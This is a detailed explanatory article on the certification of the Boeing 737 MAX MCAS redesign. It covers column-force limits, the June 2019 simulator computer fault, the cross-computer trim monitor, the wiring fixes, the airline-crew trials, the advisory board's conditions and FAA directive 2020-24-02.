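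Both surfaces work in the same airflow, so airspeed approximately cancels out of the inequality. But the force a pilot feels for a given elevator angle grows with airspeed, so an aeroplane can satisfy the moment condition and still require more column force than the pilot can hold. The second condition therefore limits column force.

Section 25.143 of the US airworthiness code (14 CFR) limits the pitch force a pilot may need to apply to a conventional control wheel in certification tests. The limit is 75 pounds (about 34 kilograms) for a short pull with both hands, 50 pounds for a short pull with one hand, and 10 pounds for a force held over a long period. Because the long-term limit is so much lower, control with the column alone can only be a temporary measure that gives the crew time to trim.

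On the accident flights, repeated MCAS commands moved the stabilizer so far that the pilots could no longer counter it with the control column. The Ethiopian crew could not correct it with the trim wheel either. The FAA interpreted the recorded data as indicating very high forces on the wheel, which it attributed to a badly out-of-trim stabilizer combined with excessive airspeed. Both conditions worsened as the flight went on, so the wheel became harder to turn as the crew ran out of time.

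The FAA says the new software limits how far out of trim any foreseeable failure of the Speed Trim System can put the aeroplane, so that pilots can control pitch with the column without exceptional skill, strength or alertness. The agency did not tell commenters how many pounds of pull the column would need at that limit, so a reader cannot tell how much margin the aeroplane has against that standard.

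On older 737s, pulling the column back raises the elevator and also opens switches at the base of the column that stop a nose-down trim command. The MAX has the same switches, but its software bypasses them while MCAS is giving a command, because MCAS is meant to work while the pilot is pulling. Two commenters wanted the MAX to behave more like earlier models, and the FAA replied that those switches would not allow MCAS to activate at all.

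Pulling the column on a MAX thus opposes MCAS but does not interrupt it. Only the thumb switches or the cutout switches do that. When other commenters asked whether earlier 737s needed a similar fix to their Speed Trim, the agency said they did not, because they have full-time column switches. On the MAX, the inequality has to serve the same purpose as those switches, at least for the few seconds of an MCAS command.

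### How far "always" reaches

The FAA writes that the command limit ensures the crew will "always" be able to manoeuvre with the column alone. It then describes the result as being able to maintain level flight without the trim or cutout switches, which is a lower standard. Level flight needs the two moments to balance, while manoeuvring also needs the reserve *m*. The FAA does not say how large the reserve is, for example how steep a climb or turn it allows.

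The FAA's advisory board judged that controlling the aeroplane does not take exceptional strength "within the certificated envelope". The FAA flight-tested the manual trim wheel at speeds up to the maximum operating speed, in the most critical configurations and with the stabilizer well beyond any position that a failure of the new MCAS could produce. Neither the judgement nor the tests cover an aeroplane that has exceeded its maximum operating speed, and a crew busy with a false alarm can let the speed build up, as happened on the Ethiopian flight. The revised checklist for a runaway stabilizer therefore includes controlling airspeed with the thrust levers among the steps that pilots must memorize.

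Boeing also extended the MCAS operating range to lower speeds. The maintenance manual used to give the range for these trim commands as Mach 0.2 to 0.84, and with the new software it gives Mach 0.15 to 0.84. The change improves the way column force builds up as the aeroplane approaches a stall. The FAA accepted it on analysis that relies on the simulator model, because an aeroplane can stall at such low Mach numbers only when it is very light and at low altitude, and nobody can test that safely in flight.

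The limit measures the stabilizer's movement from its position at the first activation, so it does not directly measure how much elevator is left. For an aeroplane in trim, the two are equivalent. If the aeroplane is already nose-heavy and the pilot is holding some back pressure, the same movement leaves less elevator, as the invented example showed. It is not clear from the FAA's description whether the limit allows for this.

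The agency also does not say whether the limit is fixed or varies with speed. One of its descriptions has MCAS stopping at a point suited to "current operating conditions", which suggests a variable limit, but another refers to "a limit value". At low speed the limit must exceed 2.5 degrees, or a single proper activation would shut MCAS off. At high speed each degree of stabilizer movement has more effect, so a fixed limit sized for low speed would allow a much stronger nose-down push than one high-speed command.

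The FAA told commenters that no foreseeable failure now calls for a time-critical action "beyond normal pitch attitude control using the column alone". That assurance is limited to the Speed Trim System and to failures that the analysis considered foreseeable. The software cannot stop a pilot from trimming the nose too far down. The assurance also assumes that a pilot pulls the column, which must still happen promptly when the airplane is close to the ground.

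Boeing asked the FAA to clarify the statement that safe flight no longer depends on the timeliness of an emergency procedure, since every response to a fault must be somewhat timely. The FAA kept its wording but explained that, in the original design, the crew had to use secondary controls quickly and in a particular way, either by giving long trim inputs instead of several short ones or by running the runaway stabilizer procedure. With the new design, the crew needs only the primary control, the column, to keep the aeroplane under basic control.

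The strongest argument for the redesign is that pulling back on the control column is now supposed to be enough to counter MCAS. Pilots do this instinctively when the nose drops, and both accident crews did it, but under the original design it was not enough.

### What commenters asked about MCAS's authority

The FAA published its proposed directive on 6 August 2020 and received about 230 submissions. Some commenters thought the new limits left MCAS too weak. Two feared that a single activation would leave the system unavailable if needed later in the flight. The FAA answered that the limit applies to each high-AOA event and that MCAS resets in between. Another commenter doubted that the stabilizer could move fast enough when the AOA rises quickly, a reasonable concern because a full command takes more than nine seconds. The agency replied that it and Boeing had tested the rate in various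 conditions and found that MCAS worked as intended. Boeing could not reduce MCAS's authority until it was harmless, because the stabilizer movement has to make the column heavy enough to satisfy the handling rules.

A larger group worried that MCAS could still do too much. Some asked whether a combination of MCAS commands and pilot inputs could bring back the repeated activations. The FAA said it could not, because the trim switches no longer reset the system. One commenter asked about pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections become synchronised with the aeroplane's motion and make it worse. The FAA had checked for this throughout its flight tests and found that the MAX is not prone to it, whether MCAS is working, switched off or activating falsely. Others wanted MCAS disabled near the ground. The FAA answered that crews usually have the flaps out below about 1,000 feet,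 which keeps MCAS off. MCAS can still activate during the climb after flap retraction, as it did on both accident flights.

Several commenters wanted a better way to disable MCAS, either a dedicated off switch or a return to the cutout switches of earlier 737s. On those aeroplanes one switch stops the computer's trim commands and the other stops the pilots' electric trim, so a crew can disable the automatic function and keep the thumb switches. On the MAX the two switches are wired in series, so either one cuts off both the computer's and the pilots' electric trim, as happened to the Ethiopian crew.

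The FAA declined both ideas because the crew has no reason to touch the cutout switches after a fault that the software detects. That reason is convincing, but when the software misses a fault, the crew still has only an all-or-nothing switch. The case for keeping that design depends on the crew being able to control the airplane with the column alone.

Pilots' unions, the Emirates' aviation authority and Ethiopian Airlines all questioned whether pilots could turn the manual trim wheel after cutting off electric trim. One commenter said moving the stabilizer one degree takes 15 turns of the wheel, and suggested a yearly strength test for pilots. The FAA had Boeing analyse the forces and measure the strength of a range of men and women on a mock-up of the wheels. The FAA then checked the calculated forces in flight. Existing guidance on section 25.143 did not cover the trim wheel, so the regulators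 had to decide separately how Boeing should show compliance. The FAA concluded that turning the wheel takes no exceptional strength and did not adopt the yearly test.

Others asked for a light, message or voice to announce each proper activation. The FAA replied that the trim wheels between the pilots turn visibly and audibly whenever the stabilizer moves, and that another signal could distract a crew recovering from a high AOA. But the wheels also turned on the accident flights, and Speed Trim turns them routinely in manual flight, so a pilot cannot tell from the movement alone that something is wrong. A stronger argument against adding a signal is that the crew no longer needs to identify MCAS to stay in control.

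The families of the Ethiopian flight's victims, the Turkish aviation authority and others asked for the data behind the design. Their requests included the MCAS safety analysis with its fault trees and all the data used to reach the FAA's findings. The FAA refused, saying that Boeing had designated this material as proprietary, that the Trade Secrets Act bars the agency from releasing it, and that forced disclosure would make manufacturers less open with regulators. It argued that its technical summary of nearly 100 pages had been enough for informed comment.

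The FAA published the 5.5-degree threshold for the sensor comparison, and commenters disputed it. For the command limit, the FAA's description of the system gave the logic, the reset times and the purpose, but not the value. An outsider can check that the limit would stop a runaway series of commands, but would need numbers held by Boeing and the regulators to check whether it would do so early enough. The foreign authorities that examined the design saw the same Boeing data as the FAA, and the independent advisory board tested the redesign in Boeing's engineering simulator. The FAA's board flew conditions across the normal, operational and limit envelopes, as far as the simulator could reproduce them, and found the changes compliant and safe.

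## The flight computer and wiring faults found during the redesign

The sensor comparison, the one-activation rule and the maximum command limit all run in a flight control computer (FCC), so they protect the aeroplane only if the computer performs them correctly and sends out the result. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing the new software in a Boeing simulator found that a fault in the computer could push the nose down without MCAS activating. The wider review of the trim system also found wiring in which a short circuit could move the stabilizer without a command from a computer.

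### The simulator test of June 2019

A computer stores data as bits, each either 1 or 0. A neutron produced by cosmic rays can flip a bit in memory, and this radiation is stronger at the altitudes where airliners fly. The computer's output can then be wrong even though the program and the sensor data are correct. FAA rules require the designers of critical electronics to allow for such errors.

*Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* (Gates, 2019), a Seattle Times article that relies mainly on unnamed people at Boeing and the FAA, gives the fullest public account of the test. Two FAA engineering test pilots took part, along with a pilot from the FAA group that evaluates aircraft for airline use. The session covered 33 scenarios, which the testers created by flipping five bits at once in an FCC's microprocessor. They counted the five flips as a single fault because one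 cause might change all five bits, and they chose the bits with the two crashes in mind.

In one scenario, a false bit indicated that MCAS was engaged when it was not. That signal bypasses the column switches, so pulling back on the column did not stop the trim. A second false bit drove the stabilizer nose-down, and the other three false bits added complications. The pilots faced much the same emergency as the accident crews, although MCAS had not commanded any trim.

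On the first run the pilots followed the runaway stabilizer procedure and recovered. They thought it had taken too long, and that a less attentive pilot might have done worse. They then flew the scenario again and deliberately waited before responding. One of the three failed to recover. An FAA source told Gates that this was the pilot who represented a typical airline captain. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, confirmed the outcome to a Senate subcommittee, saying "there was one or so that could not recover successfully".

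Gates does not say how long the delay was, so the result does not show how many seconds a crew would have had to respond. Three pilots are also too few to estimate how often airline crews would fail. But the FAA needed to know only whether one fault could destroy the aeroplane if the pilots were slow to respond, and the second run showed that it could.

A few days after the test, the aviation news site The Air Current explained the fault differently, writing that the processor had become overloaded with data and that the test pilot's thumb switches had stopped responding. A person familiar with the tests told Gates that this was wrong. Claims Journal (2019) also reported that the pilots had difficulty stopping the stabilizer with the thumb switches, so they may have had this difficulty even if The Air Current misidentified its cause.

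Boeing had rated the failure as major, assuming the crew could deal with it. After the test the rating became catastrophic, and FAA rules do not allow any single fault to have a catastrophic result, however unlikely the fault is. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, told Gates that he could not imagine this combination of errors happening. Another of Gates's sources said that it had never occurred in 200 million flight hours on the same computer in the older 737 NG. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NG has no MCAS to bypass the column switches.

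### Why the limits on MCAS could not contain the fault

None of the new MCAS rules applied to the failure in the simulator. The sensors agreed, so the split-vane monitor had nothing to detect. The one-activation rule and the maximum command limit apply only when MCAS activates, and it had not. Even if a limit had applied, the faulty computer would have had to enforce it.

A limit written into a control law restricts only the commands that a working computer calculates. A corrupted output from a faulty computer could keep the stabilizer motor running for as long as the pilots allowed it, so the computer's real authority over the stabilizer was much larger than the MCAS limits.

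MCAS had also weakened the protection provided by the column switches, which did not depend on the computer's calculations. Satcom Guru's *Connecting Dots from Command to Action* (2019) describes MCAS as an intrusion on the 737's long-held stabilizer logic. The FCC sends the signal that bypasses the switches, so this protection against wrong computer commands came to depend on the same computer.

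The earlier software review could not have caught this. The FAA's advisory board examined the software package in May 2019 and found strong evidence that the code met its requirements. But the board had assumed that the requirements were complete, and they lacked enough protection against a failed processor.

### From P12.1.1 to P12.1.2

The version then under review, P12.1.1, contained the sensor comparison, the new activation and reset rules, and the maximum command limit. Its successor, P12.1.2, which went into service, kept these features and added checks between the two flight control computers. It also modified the limit on total trim and changed how the autopilot behaves near a stall.

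Boeing chose to make the two flight control computers check each other, a larger change than one standard remedy, which is to have a second processor inside the same computer check the first. Since the 1980s, the 737's automatic trim had used one computer on each flight and kept the other as a spare, swapping them on the next flight. According to Levin's *Delays in Boeing Max return began with simulator near-crash*, the two interacted only minimally, while newer Boeing and Airbus designs use three computers that monitor one another.

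The change took much longer than Boeing expected. In August 2019 the company hoped to have the new software ready for testing by late September and approved in October. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Levin that he and some graduate students could rewrite MCAS in a couple of days, although the FAA would not accept the result. Linking the computers was harder. A new connection might let a short circuit in one disable the other, and data arriving a fraction of a second apart might make two working computers disagree.

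The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wanted more complete documents than Boeing first supplied. In December they commented on the software certification plan, and Boeing (2019) resubmitted it and asked for a quick response.

### Two processing lanes in each computer

Each FCC has two processors, Lane 1 and Lane 2. Lane 2 determines whether MCAS should be engaged and sends the result to Lane 1, which transmits the signal that bypasses the column switches and sets the speed of the stabilizer motor. In the new software, Lane 1 transmits this signal only if the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, so a false signal from Lane 2 is now blocked when the flaps are down or the autopilot is on.

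Lane 1 also runs a software version of the column switches. If Lane 2 commands trim in one direction while the elevator is deflected far in the other, Lane 1 blocks the command, even if the mechanical switch has failed. Boeing set the software threshold slightly beyond the mechanical one so that the two would not interfere.

These checks do not catch a false MCAS signal in manual flight with the flaps up, when MCAS is supposed to work. In those conditions, Lane 1 cannot distinguish the false signal from a valid one, and while the signal is on, the software copy does not block nose-down trim. Catching the error requires a second calculation from outside the faulty computer.

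### How the cross-FCC trim monitor works

The cross-FCC trim monitor runs in Lane 2 of both flight control computers (FCCs). One FCC controls trim while the other is on standby. The standby FCC switches to the same data as the active one and calculates what the trim command should be. Each monitor then compares the commands that both FCCs are sending with its own calculation.

A counter runs up while a command differs from the calculation and runs down while they match. Once the counter reaches one second, the FCC that detected the difference takes over the Speed Trim System, including MCAS. It also signals Lane 1 of the other FCC to block the trim commands from that computer's Lane 2, so the shutdown does not depend on the failed processor.

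At the MCAS trim rate, a continuous false command would move the stabilizer about a quarter of a degree before the monitor stopped it, roughly a tenth of the largest MCAS command. An intermittent fault could take longer to trip the monitor. The extra time depends on how quickly the counter runs down, which the FAA does not specify.

Because both computers use the same data, the monitor can find a wrong calculation but not a wrong input. The split-vane monitor still has to catch bad sensor readings. In August 2019, Gates had described a different arrangement, in which each computer would use its own sensors and neither would act if they disagreed. Flight tests showed the difficulty of comparing computers that use different inputs. The STAB OUT OF TRIM warning light came on because the two FCCs had received different data, and Boeing had to revise the software.

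The pilots do not have to diagnose the computer fault. What they notice depends on what the aeroplane is doing.

| Situation | What the crew sees |
|---|---|
| Manual flight | SPEED TRIM FAIL lights up when the crew recall the caution lights in the descent, if the faulty FCC can still report its failure. |
| The faulty FCC's autopilot is on | The autopilot disconnects with a warning sound and light. It will not engage again on that FCC, but the other autopilot may still work. |
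| The aeroplane can continue an automatic landing after a failure | NO AUTOLAND appears. |
| On the ground below 30 knots | STAB OUT OF TRIM lights up, and the checklist tells the crew not to take off. |

The light on the ground ensures that mechanics examine the aeroplane before the next flight, even if the failed computer cannot report its own fault. The software also tests the switches that the monitor uses to block commands, at power-up and after every landing, because a monitor that had failed unnoticed would offer no protection.

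With only two flight control computers (FCCs), a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. A faulty FCC might block the healthy one and continue to send its own false commands. The FAA and Boeing included this case in simulator evaluations with four airline crews. In two of the seven scenarios, one with the autopilot on and the other in manual flight, an FCC both issued a false trim command and wrongly tripped the monitor. Each crew flew at least four of the seven scenarios. The FAA concluded that the evaluations supported Boeing's analysis, but it did not publish the crews' response times.

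The monitor has two other limits. It does not run while both autopilots are flying the aeroplane together, or during certain automatic landings and go-arounds. It also cannot detect a software error that gives the same wrong answer in both FCCs, which run the same program. Protection against such errors depends on how Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplies the FCC, write and check the software. They developed P12.1.2 to the most demanding assurance level in civil aviation.

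### Wiring that could move the stabilizer

The motor that tilts the stabilizer needs a signal on its arm wire, which enables it, and another on its control wire, which makes it turn. If both wires touched a third wire carrying 28 volts, the motor could receive both signals and start moving the stabilizer. The cross-FCC trim monitor could not stop this movement, because no FCC would have sent a command for it to block.

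Section 25.1707 of the US airworthiness code (14 CFR) requires enough distance between certain wires that a wiring failure cannot create a hazard. The rule dates from 2007 and applies to the MAX but not to earlier 737s. When the FAA reviewed the entire stabilizer control system, it found that the arm and control wiring on the MAX did not meet this standard. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the original certification should have eliminated the fault because the rule was already in force. EASA then checked the wiring of the MAX's electronically controlled spoilers, the panels on top of the wing, and found it acceptable.

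Boeing separated existing wires or added new ones in 12 areas of the aeroplane, some in the electrical equipment bay and others in the tail. The FAA required these changes in the same directive as the new software. Mechanics had to alter the wiring of each aeroplane by hand.

### The runaways that still depend on the crew

EASA concluded that no single failure in the flight control system or its input signals can now cause a runaway stabilizer like those in the accidents. It also reported that the monitoring stops any unintended nose-down command from which the crew could not easily recover by hand. Pilots must still handle some runaways, and for cases "not shown to be extremely improbable", EASA examined the crew's expected reactions and the use of the manual trim wheel.

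The report does not name these cases. One may be a faulty FCC that has shut out the healthy one, since the FAA and Boeing tested how crews would cope with that failure. EASA found Boeing's assumptions about the pilots reasonable and the greatest force needed on the trim wheel acceptable, provided crews have the revised checklists and training. For one failure, in the function that returns the stabilizer to its proper trim position, EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. It planned to complete its own assessment after the aeroplane returned to service.

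The FAA was more confident. In its reply to the Indonesian investigators, it wrote that the need for the runaway stabilizer checklist would be "extremely improbable" and that the procedure "should never be needed". This is hard to reconcile with EASA's statement if both cover the same failures. The FAA was answering a recommendation that arose from the Lion Air accident and may have had only MCAS in mind, while EASA was considering every way the stabilizer could run away. EASA's wording is the safer guide for pilot training because it does not imply that only the old design needed the checklist.

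The revised checklist now also applies when the stabilizer moves in a way that does not suit the flight conditions, even if the movement is not continuous. On both accident flights, MCAS had moved the stabilizer in separate bursts, which made the movement harder to recognize as a runaway. If the movement continues, the crew must still use the cutout switches and the trim wheel.

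## The FAA's review and the November 2020 directive

In the original certification, the FAA had delegated decisions on the MCAS safety documents to Boeing employees. For the redesign, FAA staff made every finding of compliance (the formal decision that a part of a design meets a rule) for the flight control and display software. Boeing still designed the changes, wrote the analyses and ran most of the tests, so the quality of the review depended on how closely the FAA examined Boeing's evidence.

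### Who tested and who judged

The FAA says its review took more than 60,000 hours of work over more than 22 months, with more than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff assigned full time. The total includes about 50 hours of the agency's own flight or simulator tests and its analysis of more than 4,000 hours of flight and simulator testing by Boeing. One passage in the summary calls all 4,000 hours flight testing, but two others include simulator hours in that figure, which is the more cautious reading.

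Boeing tested for about 80 hours for each of the FAA's 50. The choice of tests matters more than the number of hours, so the ratio is less damning than it looks. One simulator session of well-chosen failures revealed the most serious fault of the review, the computer failure of June 2019. But the FAA's 50 hours had to cover every question the agency wanted to answer with its own measurements.

This division of labour is normal in certification. The manufacturer writes a plan that lists the affected rules and how it will show compliance with each, by calculation, laboratory test, simulator or flight. The FAA must accept that plan and the individual test plans, and it checks that the simulator or aeroplane used in a test matches the design. It then reviews selected data and may repeat any test.

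The agency also decided that the redesign was neither "substantial" nor "significant", two terms that determine how far a changed aircraft must meet newer rules. Boeing therefore had to meet only the rules that already applied to the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended assessing how every change to an older design affects the whole aircraft, but the FAA deferred that recommendation to future policy. For the MAX, the agency still reviewed more than the changed parts, which is how it found the stabilizer wiring fault.

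### The integrated safety analysis

Boeing used three standard methods to find out what could go wrong. A functional hazard assessment starts with what a system does and rates how bad it would be if that function stopped or worked incorrectly. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with a part and traces the effects of its failure up through the system. A fault tree starts with a bad outcome and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it, with a probability for each.

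Boeing applied these methods separately to the flight control computers and the stabilizer. It then wrote one integrated analysis of the Speed Trim System, including the equipment that feeds data to MCAS and the equipment it drives. The FAA could therefore follow a fault from a sensor to the stabilizer in a single document. This was a sensible answer to the original error, since the danger of MCAS had come from how a sensor, a control law and a crew interacted.

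The FAA used the analysis to look for Speed Trim System failures that required exceptional skill or a fast reaction from the pilots, and for any other single fault that could be catastrophic. It found neither, and simulator tests of failures supported the analysis. Such an analysis can cover only the failures that its writers think of or that a test reveals, and the previous version of the software had also looked complete until the simulator session of June 2019.

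### Flight tests with and without MCAS

FAA pilots flew the certification tests in a real aeroplane. They checked that the new software worked as intended, and that the aeroplane could continue and land safely after a complete failure of the Speed Trim System, including MCAS.

Further flights tested stalls with MCAS on and off, and the FAA concluded that the aeroplane's basic stall characteristics met the rules in both cases. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had suspected that MCAS worked as a protection against stalling. If the aeroplane stalls acceptably without MCAS, it does not depend on MCAS for that protection.

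The conclusion is hard to reconcile with another in the same summary, where the FAA lists the two stall rules, sections 25.201 and 25.203, among those that require more column force than the MAX would have without its added stability. The FAA does not explain the difference. "Basic" probably refers to how the aeroplane behaves in the stall itself, while the shortfall in column force concerns the approach to the stall.

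Boeing did not repeat every test on every version of the aeroplane. It argued that the versions were similar enough for flight results from the smaller 737-7 to apply to the rest of the MAX family, and for simulator results from the 737-8 to apply to the longer 737-9.

### Four airline crews and seven failures

Because test pilots cannot represent airline crews, Boeing also ran trials in an engineering simulator with four crews, each a captain and a first officer, from airlines that flew the MAX. Three crews were from the United States and one was from abroad. FAA test pilots and human factors specialists helped to plan and run the trials, and European and Canadian specialists watched. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing chose the scenarios based on how hard the failures were to detect and manage. The crews flew realistic flights without being told to take particular actions.

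The FAA lists seven scenarios. The right-hand column relates each one to the design.

| Failure | Why it is a useful test |
|---|---|
| One vane reads wrong by less than 5.5 degrees | The split-vane monitor does not react, so MCAS keeps working with a slightly wrong input. |
| The Mach number is wrong during a go-around | MCAS uses Mach to set its threshold and the size of its command. |
| One vane reads wrong by 40 degrees | The monitor should disable MCAS, but the crew still faces false warnings. |
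| A vane breaks off just as the aeroplane lifts its nose for take-off | This resembles the start of the Ethiopian flight. |
| The pitch attitude is wrong | The crew cannot trust a basic flight instrument. |
| A computer sends false trim and wrongly trips the monitor, with the autopilot on | The faulty computer can shut out the healthy one. |
| The same computer failure in manual flight | The pilot has to notice the trim movement while flying by hand. |

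Each crew flew at least four of the seven scenarios, because sessions were short and because the FAA did not want crews to meet several failures with similar effects. The second reason is sound, since a crew that has just handled one false stick shaker is no longer surprised by the next. But this left very few observations. If each of the four crews flew four scenarios, there were 16 runs, an average of between two and three per scenario.

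Even if four crews all handle a malfunction well, the rate at which crews mishandle it could still be higher than any airline would accept. If one airline crew in five would mishandle it, the chance that four crews would all handle it well is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. For two crews, the chance is 64 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one crew in a hundred would mishandle it, Boeing would have needed to test about 300 crews and find none that did.

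Small trials are much better at finding design faults that affect many crews. If a misleading light or a confusing checklist would cause errors in half of all crews, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of four crews would make such an error. Section 25.1302, the rule behind these trials, requires equipment that trained pilots can use safely, without errors caused by the design. The trials were reasonable evidence of whether the equipment met that requirement, although the FAA published only its conclusions.

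The FAA also wanted the trials to validate the assumptions about pilots behind the new design, which is harder. In September 2019, the NTSB had recommended that the agency work with human factors experts to develop tools to check such assumptions. The FAA replied that it would consider this in a wider research plan, so the MAX returned to service before those tools existed.

The FAA's Technical Advisory Board, which also used a Boeing engineering simulator, reported that the device did not move and that the forces on its manual trim wheel were unlike those of the aeroplane, so the board did not evaluate them. Tests in such a device can show whether a crew recognizes a failure and picks the right checklist, but not whether the crew could turn the wheel against the load of a badly trimmed aeroplane at high speed.

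The FAA covered that gap with strength measurements on a mock-up and with its own flights. Each part of the problem therefore has some evidence, but the agency describes no trial in which an unprepared airline crew faced the alarms and realistic wheel forces together. The lack of such a trial matters less than it would have in 2018, because the new software is meant to make the wheel unnecessary after an MCAS fault, but it still matters for the runaways that crews must handle themselves.

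### The stick shaker and its circuit breaker

A false angle-of-attack reading can still set off the stick shaker, and the crew has no ordinary way to silence it. Pilots' unions and some foreign authorities wanted the checklist to let the crew pull the shaker's circuit breaker.

FAA guidance calls for a way to suppress a false alert if it interferes with safe operation. The FAA decided that this alert did not, because it rated the effect as major rather than hazardous. It relied on simulator tests by FAA and Boeing pilots, on the four airline crews, and on similar failures on the 737 NG. The board found no objective evidence for a hazardous rating. The NG record is probably the strongest evidence the FAA used, since four crews are a small sample.

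The FAA tested whether pilots could silence the stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. Six of its pilots flew 42 test cases over 15.5 hours in a simulator. All six eventually pulled the right breaker, but none did so while properly strapped in, and one had to leave his seat and search for some time. In one case, pulling a neighbouring breaker by mistake also silenced the shaker but created new hazards that the crew did not detect. The pilots were 168 to 198 centimetres tall, but the rule on reaching cockpit controls covers pilots as short as 157 centimetres, and shorter pilots would probably have had more difficulty. The FAA judged the noise to be the smaller risk and left the breaker out of its checklist.

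### The Technical Advisory Board

The board's task was to challenge the assumptions of both Boeing and the FAA office that oversees Boeing. Eight of its 12 members came from the FAA, and the others from NASA, the US Air Force and the Volpe Center, a transport research centre within the US Department of Transportation. The board was independent of the people who had approved the first MCAS, but its members all came from the government, most of them from the FAA. It also worked from material that Boeing presented between May 2019 and October 2020.

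The FAA's board found the redesign compliant and safe, provided that Boeing and the agency met 11 conditions before the aeroplane flew again, and the board later closed all 11.

| | Condition | How the board closed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit Boeing's process for developing system designs. | The FAA completed the audit, and the board accepted Boeing's final summary. |
| 2 | Analyse spoiler failures in combination with trim and MCAS failures. | Boeing documented how its separate analyses covered them. |
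| 3 | Submit the final MCAS fault trees. | Boeing supplied them in August 2020. |
| 4 | Explain a design error in a monitor of the automatic trim. | Boeing supplied a root-cause analysis. |
| 5 | Deal with the computer fault of June 2019. | The board tested the new monitors in the simulator. |
| 6 | Make the SPEED TRIM FAIL checklist cover MCAS. | Boeing changed the checklist. |
| 7 | List AOA DISAGREE as possible evidence of unreliable airspeed. | Boeing changed the checklist. |
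| 8 | Consider merging the checklists for sensor disagreement and unreliable airspeed. | The board accepted separate checklists because of the new training. |
| 9 | Submit the final computer-based training. | The board reviewed it, and Boeing made changes. |
| 10 | Decide whether pilots need special training on trim wheel forces. | The FAA added training on the trim system. |
| 11 | Correct a table that listed MCAS under the wrong system. | The FAA corrected the table. |

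Some conditions concerned paperwork, but others addressed weak points in the safety case. The fault trees the board first saw had inconsistent probabilities, and Boeing explained that it was still editing them. The board wanted to know what had caused the monitor error because otherwise nobody could tell whether similar mistakes remained in the new design.

The board also wanted to know whether a false angle of attack could upset controls other than the stabilizer. On the Ethiopian flight, the aeroplane had rolled slightly from side to side while the rudder moved back and forth after the left vane failed. A Boeing engineer showed the members stability data for a vane with a high reading, and they accepted that the margins were safe.

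Trim wheel forces were harder to settle. By Boeing's figures, they exceeded 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms) within the normal and operational envelopes, and no FAA rule sets a maximum for the wheel. The board recommended that the FAA evaluate the forces in a full flight simulator, but later accepted a Boeing report instead and closed the item. The FAA's own flights make this substitution less troubling.

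The board did not make that recommendation, or seven others, a condition for the return to service. It reasoned that the eight went beyond MCAS and that most also applied to the 737 NG, which had a long service record. Four of the eight were still open when the grounding ended.

One open item concerned the priority of alerts. Under the rules, amber is for cautions and red is for conditions that need immediate action. AOA DISAGREE and the matching airspeed alert appear in amber, yet both send the crew to a checklist with steps they must perform immediately from memory. The board wanted Boeing to rank the alerts so that a busy crew would know which to handle first, and it left the item open until Boeing committed to a longer-term solution. Boeing also had yet to consider adding a checklist step for disengaging the autothrottle, which controls engine power, after a trim failure.

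The other two open items were about pilots. The board could not verify how airlines around the world train their crews, so it could not comment on what those crews could reasonably be expected to do. It asked for an international study of pilot training, and for extra trim training for all 737 pilots and perhaps for pilots of every airliner type. The FAA had adopted the trim training for the 737 but had not decided on other types. The board's reservation is important because section 25.1302 assumes trained pilots, and the board could not confirm that assumption for the worldwide fleet.

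### What the directive ordered

Airworthiness directive 2020-24-02 took effect on 20 November 2020, two days after the FAA lifted the grounding, and replaced the emergency directive of 2018. It applied to MAXs that had received their airworthiness certificates before the grounding. Boeing had to build the changes it required into all other MAXs before they received their certificates.

| Requirement | What the operator had to do |
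|---|---|
| Flight control software | Install the new version in both computers and verify the installation. |
| Flight manual | Remove the instructions added in 2018 and insert new and revised checklists. |
| Display software | Install the version that enables AOA DISAGREE, and remove stickers that marked certain controls as inoperative. |
| Stabilizer wiring | Separate the wires that could move the stabilizer if they shorted together. |
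| AOA sensors | Test the calibration and heaters of both vanes. |
| Readiness flight | Fly each aeroplane before it returns to service. |
| Equipment list | Adopt stricter conditions before flying with certain systems out of order. |

An airline may fly with some equipment broken if an approved minimum equipment list allows it. Under the old list, a MAX could leave with only one working flight control computer (FCC). The new list requires both, because the cross-FCC trim monitor compares them. Speed Trim, its warning light and the pilots' thumb switches must also work. Airlines may still fly with a failed vane heater if they avoid icing conditions. The aviation authority of the United Arab Emirates wanted to end that exception because crews cannot always avoid ice, but the FAA answered that the effects of an unheated vane would not be hazardous.

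The FAA required pilot training separately from the directive, through its Flight Standardization Board, which decides what pilots must learn for each aircraft type. In March 2019 the board tried an early version of the new software and found no difference in handling between the NG and the MAX, whether MCAS was working or had failed. It provisionally decided that ground training was enough. By September 2020, after evaluations at London Gatwick with airline crews and the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities, the FAA required simulator training too.

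In the simulator, pilots had to experience an MCAS activation near the stall, a runaway stabilizer that they trimmed by hand, and a false AOA reading on take-off. They also practised turning the trim wheel together. Boeing had proposed this one-time session partly because the aeroplane had been out of service for more than a year, so the change of mind was not an admission that the two aeroplanes fly differently. The session gave crews practice with the failures that had caught the accident crews unprepared.

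### Objections to the directive

The families of the Ethiopian flight's victims objected to the basic design and availability of MCAS, and asked for a third source of angle-of-attack readings and for the safety data. Others wanted Boeing to remove MCAS. The FAA replied that its rules allow manufacturers to use such systems to meet the handling requirements. The design is therefore lawful, but the FAA did not address whether changing the airframe would have been better, which it regards as the manufacturer's choice.

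Ethiopian Airlines, the Turkish aviation authority and others made a more specific proposal, that the flight computer should detect a broken vane and ignore its reading. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane's heater failed at the moment its reading jumped, and a computer that combined the two signals could have recognized that the vane had broken off. The FAA declined because no rule requires this ability, and because the crew already receives a warning about the heater and a checklist for finding reliable data. The proposal deserved a fuller answer, because it would have helped the computer tell which of two disagreeing vanes was at fault.

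Pilots and airlines also disagreed about the checklists. The British pilots' union and Ethiopian Airlines wanted a combined checklist for unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer in certain failures, because the accident crews had faced both at once. The main US airline association and the Southwest pilots' union complained that the runaway stabilizer checklist had too many steps to memorize. The FAA replied that a checklist must suit every failure, and that combining actions into one step would not reduce their number. It added that, with the new MCAS, the order of the two checklists is no longer critical.

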